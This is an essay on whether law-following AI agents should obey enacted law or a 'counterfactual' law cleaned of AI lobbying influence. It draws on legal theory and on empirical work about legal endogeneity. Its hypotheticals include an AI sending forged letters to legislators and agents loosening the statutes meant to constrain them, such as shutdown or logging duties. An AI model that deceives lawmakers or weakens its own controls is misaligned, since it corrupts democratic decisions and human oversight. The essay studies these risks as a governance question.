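In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a "white couple", though it drew couples of other races. O'Keefe and colleagues use the episode to explain why people distrust AI systems that follow values their developers picked. Developers are a small and unrepresentative group, and anyone who doesn't share their politics has reason to object when an AI overrides a lawful request. But an AI limited only by its user's wishes will help with crimes, so it needs some other limit. O'Keefe and colleagues give four reasons for taking that limit from law.

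Their main reason for choosing law is democratic legitimacy. They concede that law's moral legitimacy "is not perfect", but think that in a republic no other single source of values has more. In the United States, two chambers with different electorates must both pass a bill, so a new law needs broad support, and courts can strike it down if it violates fundamental rights. The other reasons are procedural. People mostly agree on where to find the law, but not on where to find ethics. Legal rules are also usually clearer than ethical maxims, and courts can settle disagreements about what they mean.

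L\* does badly on all three procedural grounds wherever it departs from enacted law. For example, if L\* includes a 21-day notice period that no legislature enacted, that period appears in no recognised source, honest investigators could disagree about its length, and no court now has the authority to settle the disagreement. An official register and a tribunal would fix much of this.

On these points L\* may even do worse than a company's own values, which are at least written down. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) observe that no democratic process produced the "AI constitutions" in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave, and that no independent body settles disputes about what these documents mean. An instruction to obey L\* would probably appear in such a document. McMullan and Frazier think a company expresses little about itself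 when it simply instructs a model to follow the law. It would express more by instructing the model to follow L\*, because it would have to choose a baseline, decide whose influence to remove and say what the agent should do when the evidence is evenly split. Each choice could change how long a borrower keeps her car. She would then be living partly under the developer's values, which law-following was supposed to prevent.

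### The case for removing the AI's influence

Defenders of L\* have most to say about democratic legitimacy. Suppose a model has a slight preference for creditors that nobody at its developer intended, and legislative staff use it for ten years to draft bills on repossession, eviction and bankruptcy. A law-following agent built on the same model then obeys the resulting statutes. Borrowers are now subject to the developer's accidental values, which a legislature has approved. The complaint about Gemini applies again, but it is harder to make because the values now look like everyone's. On this view, enacted law has lost some of the authority that made it a better target than the developer's values, and L\* is an attempt to recover what citizens and their representatives would have decided without the model's influence.

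Kolt and colleagues support the first half of this argument. They trace law's legitimacy to human participation and to the expectation that lawmakers explain their decisions in public. AI drafting could weaken both even if the statutes are good, since nobody may be able to give the real reason for a clause. But they don't infer that AI should obey something other than the law in force. They say a well-designed AI should refuse to comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but warn that in less extreme cases, letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. That warning applies to L\*, since obeying it would be one way of choosing which laws to follow.

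The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want (regulatory capture), because each firm has a lot at stake and each member of the public has very little. The 10-day notice period saves the lender $300,000 a year, but that is only $15 a loan, which gives a borrower little reason to write to her legislator. A statute that lenders obtained because borrowers weren't paying attention is still law, but it is harder to describe as the public's decision.

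Unlike capture as people usually describe it, the process Lauren Edelman called legal endogeneity does not require an industry to set out to change its rules. The evidence for this process is unusually detailed.

### How employers came to define discrimination

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in general terms, without listing what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures, other employers copied them, and judges came to accept them as signs that an employer did not discriminate, often without asking whether they worked. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016), traces how this happened with procedures for harassment complaints. Judges first mentioned them in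 occasional judgments, then began to call them relevant, and in 1998 the Supreme Court approved them as a defence, all without Congress having to amend the Act.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in job discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, their term for a judge inferring from the mere presence of a policy or procedure that the employer did not discriminate. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely where plaintiffs lacked clout, and where the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive.

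Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to study who won. Law students with at least 100 hours of training had read every opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 types of policy, office and procedure. In one case that illustrates deference, the employer's policy told a woman to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused. The court acknowledged the problem but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do". In the federal trial courts, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

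Employees did much worse when judges deferred. With controls for the type of case, the court and the employee's characteristics, each procedure that a judge deferred to lowered the log-odds of the employee winning anything by 1.10. Since

e^−1.10 ≈ 0.33,

the odds fell by about two thirds, so an employee with an even chance would drop to about 25%. A procedure that the judge had actually examined and found adequate cost the employee only slightly more.

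These figures don't prove that deference decided cases, because a judge might have settled on the outcome first and mentioned the grievance procedure afterwards to justify it. Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The link was stronger among liberal judges, who were otherwise more sympathetic to employees. It also persisted when employers asked to win without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences against the employee. And even a judge who used the procedure as an excuse would have taught employers that having one helps. The sample is good evidence that regulated organisations can reshape a rule without lobbying, but it ends in 1999 and covers one area of law, so it provides little evidence of how often they do.

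That helps the case for L\* but also exposes a gap in it. Suppose every lender's agent starts sending borrowers an automated hardship questionnaire before it repossesses a car, and hardly anyone gets help as a result. After a few years, courts treat the questionnaire as proof that the lender acted in good faith. No agent lobbied for this, testified about it or drafted anything. A silent baseline removes only AI's part in lawmaking, so the courts' new view remains part of L\*. Removing it would require specifying some other way for AI agents to deal with borrowers, and there are countless possibilities. Krieger and colleagues offer a simpler remedy, in which judges check whether a procedure works before they give an employer credit for it.

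### A vote that never took place

A defender of L\* has to show that AI distorted a vote, and also explain why anyone should follow the result of an undistorted vote that never took place.

John Rawls took a similar step when he defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they had to choose without knowing their own place in society. In 1973 Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday he would have sold a painting for $100 because he did not know it was valuable. If he learns its value on Tuesday, nobody can then make him sell it for $100 by pointing out that he would have agreed on Monday.

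The objection also applies to the school cook, whose heating payment the welfare agency's AI refused because of a vote that never took place. An actual vote by representatives allows a statute to bind even the people who opposed it, but the cook's representatives did not vote for what the agency did to her.

A defender could reply that L\* binds only the AI, whose consent nobody thinks is necessary. But on that view, when a private lender's agent waits 30 days, the wait is just a precaution that a company has chosen, with no more democratic authority than the company's other values.

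Dworkin left room for a different reply, because he thought a hypothetical agreement might draw attention to some independent reason why its terms are fair. Here that reason would be that an AI should not benefit from loosening its own limits. This is a good reason to take away whatever the AI gained, but it doesn't determine whether the notice period should now be 30 days or 21.

The law on fraud suggests an answer. O'Keefe and colleagues mention that a person can cancel a contract if the other side obtained it by misrepresentation. Cancelling it generally puts both people back where they were, and the court does not enforce the contract they would have made if everyone had been honest. If courts or a regulator treated statutes this way, forged letters from an AI might justify a return to the 30-day period, which a legislature did once enact, but they would not justify 21 days. This rule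 is narrower than L\*, and adopting it means giving up on finding out what citizens would have wanted.

People sometimes act on hypothetical consent when they can't get actual consent. A surgeon, for example, operates on an unconscious patient in the belief that she would agree. But a legislature can still be consulted, since someone can tell its members about the lobbying and ask them to vote again.

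Jürgen Habermas would probably have preferred that course. *Between Facts and Norms*, Boston Review's review of his book of the same name, quotes his claim that the democratic procedure for making law is "the only postmetaphysical source of legitimacy", meaning the only one left once people no longer share a religion or a theory of natural order. He also objected to Rawls's use of hypothetical deliberation, partly because he thought that once a philosopher has worked out what imaginary people would choose, real citizens have little of importance left to decide. Under L\*, the registrar would leave citizens in the same position.

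### What a decision is supposed to settle

Joseph Raz's theory of authority bears on L\*. If two people ask an arbitrator to settle a disagreement about a debt, her ruling is useful to them only if they can find out what it is without arguing about the debt again. Raz concluded in a 1985 essay that a rule can have authority only if people can identify it without reopening the question it was meant to settle. He added that the rule must be, or at least be presented as, somebody's view of what people should do.

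L\* arguably meets the first condition. An investigator can work out what it requires by asking how legislators would have voted, without deciding whether 10 or 30 days is fairer. In practice the two questions are hard to separate, because the legislators' votes would have depended partly on which arguments convinced them, and an investigator with little other evidence may fall back on the arguments that convince her. The political fight also starts again, because the side that lost by 51 votes to 49 now has a reason to take its case to the registrar.

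The second condition is a more serious obstacle. If L\* requires lenders to wait 21 days, it does so even though no legislature or court ever decided that they should. Raz used this condition against Dworkin's theory, under which the principles that best justify a community's statutes and judgments are law even if nobody has ever endorsed them. He would have had much less trouble with an actual statute ordering AI agents to follow a registrar's list, because both the legislature and the registrar would have taken a view on what the agents should do.

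Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) explains why it matters that a law was decided by vote. People disagree in good faith about justice, including how much patience lenders owe to borrowers, yet they need a single rule to live by. A statute gives them one while the disagreement continues. Waldron thinks a statute deserves respect for doing this, even from people who think it is wrong, and that majority voting is a fair way to choose one because it gives everyone's opinion equal weight. L\* has not settled a disagreement in this way, because no one's opinion counted toward its 21 days. Following L\* would also set aside opinions that did count. The AI may have swayed five of the members who voted for the shorter period, but nobody suspects that it swayed the other 46.

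A defender could turn this argument around, because a thousand copies of one model might upset the equal weight that makes majority voting fair. The point has some force if the copies pretend to be a thousand borrowers. But a member who is convinced by an AI's honest argument and changes her mind is still voting on her own opinion. Waldron's account gives a good reason to discount votes won by bribery or deceit, but much less reason to discount those won by persuasion.

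### Human lobbyists and the parity objection

Human lobbyists also persuade legislators, sometimes dishonestly and often for clients who have to obey the resulting law. O'Keefe and colleagues know this and still recommend enacted law. The employers Edelman studied were human, and nobody has suggested that they should obey the Civil Rights Act as it would stand if they had never set up a grievance procedure. Kolt points out that corporations, which are also artificial entities with legal powers, have used those powers to shape law for their own purposes. If enacted law is still an acceptable standard for AI despite all this influence, it is not obvious why AI lobbying should disqualify it.

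Discounting only AI influence may also make lawmaking less equal. The lenders' trade association could have afforded human lobbyists instead of its AI, but the charity that campaigned for heating payments might not have. L\* could therefore keep the lenders' victory but not the charity's.

One answer is that AI works on a different scale. Sheer volume is a weak version of this, since a rich industry can buy volume as well, and a limit on mass letter-writing could apply to both. Correlation is a better one. Suppose 100 people each draft a bill on repossession, and each drafter's own leanings typically move the notice period by 5 days in one direction or the other. If the leanings are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average across the 100 bills is typically off by only

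5/√100 = 0.5 days.

If all 100 drafters use a model that leans 5 days toward lenders, and nobody corrects it, the average is off by 5 days. Human drafters also share some leanings, since many went to the same law schools, but probably not to this extent. The calculation is a good argument for using several different models. It supports L\* only if someone can measure the lean, and then correcting the drafts would be easier.

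Deception is a weaker reason to single out AI. Forged letters from borrowers corrupt a vote whoever writes them, as do the ghostwritten articles that human lawyers have used in court. A legislature could undo the effects of deception without asking whether the liar was a machine. An argument based on deception also would not cover an unnoticed slant.

Political standing separates AI from people more sharply, since an AI system has no vote and belongs to no constituency. But an AI lobbyist usually speaks for someone who has political rights, and corporations lobby without having a vote. Legal systems already treat some outsiders differently. US law, for example, bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections and requires many people who lobby for foreign governments to register. But it does not require a foreign company to obey American law as it would stand without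 that company's lobbying. Lack of standing is therefore a good reason to restrict AI participation or require its disclosure, particularly where the influence comes from a slant that no person with political rights asked for, but a weak reason to change which law the AI obeys.

The best answer to the parity objection is that banks and AIs both have a stake in the rules that bind them, but an AI has fewer other restraints. A banker who helps to weaken a banking statute can still go to prison for fraud, and her conscience may restrain her too. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to follow the law partly because personal punishment doesn't deter them. An agent that helps to loosen the rules it was built to obey is therefore left with fewer restraints than the banker. But this reasoning mostly applies to laws that exist to control AI, such as a duty to keep activity logs or to accept a shutdown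 order. It gives little support for discounting AI's influence on a notice period that also binds every human lender in the state. A designer who took the parity objection seriously might keep counterfactual law for a short list of AI-control statutes and let the agent follow enacted law on everything else.

### Changing how laws are made

A legislature could also keep the AI bound by enacted law and protect the lawmaking process. A 2026 proposal by Kolt and colleagues would leave consequential legal decisions to humans, but it doesn't specify which decisions are consequential. Porto Alegre already complied if only the final vote counts, since its councillors voted on the water-meter ordinance themselves. If drafting also counts, the US Department of Transportation would have to rethink its plans.

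Disclosure is the mildest remedy. A bill could carry a note naming the model that drafted it, with links to the prompts and the first version. Outsiders would also want to know what the developer had told the model to do. Kolt and colleagues propose a right of access to the behaviour documents and standing instructions that developers actually use. They write that the main US and EU regulations lack most of the mechanisms they propose. McMullan and Frazier think a law requiring companies to publish their AI constitutions would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because the government may compel purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures. A rule requiring lobbyists to say when a model wrote their letters might survive for the same reason. It could currently be hard to tell who should register as a lobbyist, because the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as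 an individual whom a client pays to contact officials, which probably leaves out an AI agent.

Disclosing that an AI drafted a bill can change how legislators vote. Ramiro Rosário said that his ordinance would never have reached a vote if he had admitted that ChatGPT drafted it. This suggests that legislators care about the information, but also that they might reject a harmless bill because an AI wrote it. In the long run, it seems more likely that nobody will read the disclosures because nearly every bill will carry the same one. Naming the model also does nothing about a slant that its developer hasn't found.

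A government can also be selective about the models it uses. A 2025 executive order on "woke AI", which McMullan and Frazier discuss, has led to federal purchasing rules about the values of AI models. They think the government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, because it can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its specifications. A legislature could use the same freedom to require bias tests before its drafting office adopts a model. The danger is that the people in power decide what counts as bias. If an administration chooses the values of a model that then drafts its regulations, it may have replaced the developer's slant with its own.

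Limits on AI lobbying about AI rules follow from the argument about stake, but they would face a harder constitutional test. McMullan and Frazier explain that US courts presume content-based restrictions on speech to be unconstitutional unless the government proves that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They are writing about AI constitutions, but a ban on AI-written letters about AI regulation would also be based on content. Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what a model writes. Peter Salib argues that it doesn't, because when a model produces text "no one thereby communicates". That argument is much weaker when a trade association has told the model what to ask for. A cap on automated letters about any topic would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge, and a developer could also train its own models to stay out of debates about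 AI law.

Such limits would be easy to evade. A human lobbyist could read out a speech that a model had written, much as a union president once signed an article by Hartford-Empire's lawyers. The limits also wouldn't affect the notice period, because it isn't a rule about AI, or the hardship questionnaires, which influence courts without anyone lobbying.

The third remedy is a fresh human vote, which comes closest to achieving the purpose of L\*. Suppose investigators find that AI lobbying may have decided the 10-day amendment. The amendment would then lapse after a year unless the legislature, with the lobbying logs in front of it, passed it again. Nobody would have to work out how five wavering members would have voted without the lobbying. The result would have an official text, courts could apply it, and Waldron's reasons for respecting a statute would hold.

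Section 215 of the Patriot Act is a partial precedent. A secret court had interpreted it as permitting mass collection of telephone records, and leaked documents revealed the programme in 2013. The section was due to expire in 2015, so Congress had to vote on it again and chose to end the bulk collection. If the section had been permanent, opponents would have needed to find time and a majority to repeal it.

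If investigators flagged 200 provisions in a session and each needed half an hour of debate before a fresh vote, the legislature would spend 100 hours on them. A provision that passed 51 to 49 might also fail the second time for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an election in between. The legislature would have to decide which side bears that risk. If a suspect provision lapses unless it is passed again, opponents of any law have a reason to allege AI influence. If it stays in force until the new vote, lenders keep the 10-day period for as long as they can delay that vote.

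A second vote would not be free of AI either. The same models might lobby again or summarise the logs for busy members, and a member whom an AI persuaded the first time will usually still be persuaded. That is acceptable if she now knows where the arguments came from and still finds them good. It is more worrying if the summaries are slanted too, because the legislature would then be repeating its mistake.

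Another difficulty is that when AI lobbying defeats a bill, there is no provision to vote on again. L\* would include the bill if it would have passed without the lobbying. A legislature could copy this by letting investigators put a defeated bill back on its agenda. But if legislators never drafted a bill because the AI system they consulted didn't mention the problem, the investigators would have nothing to send back.
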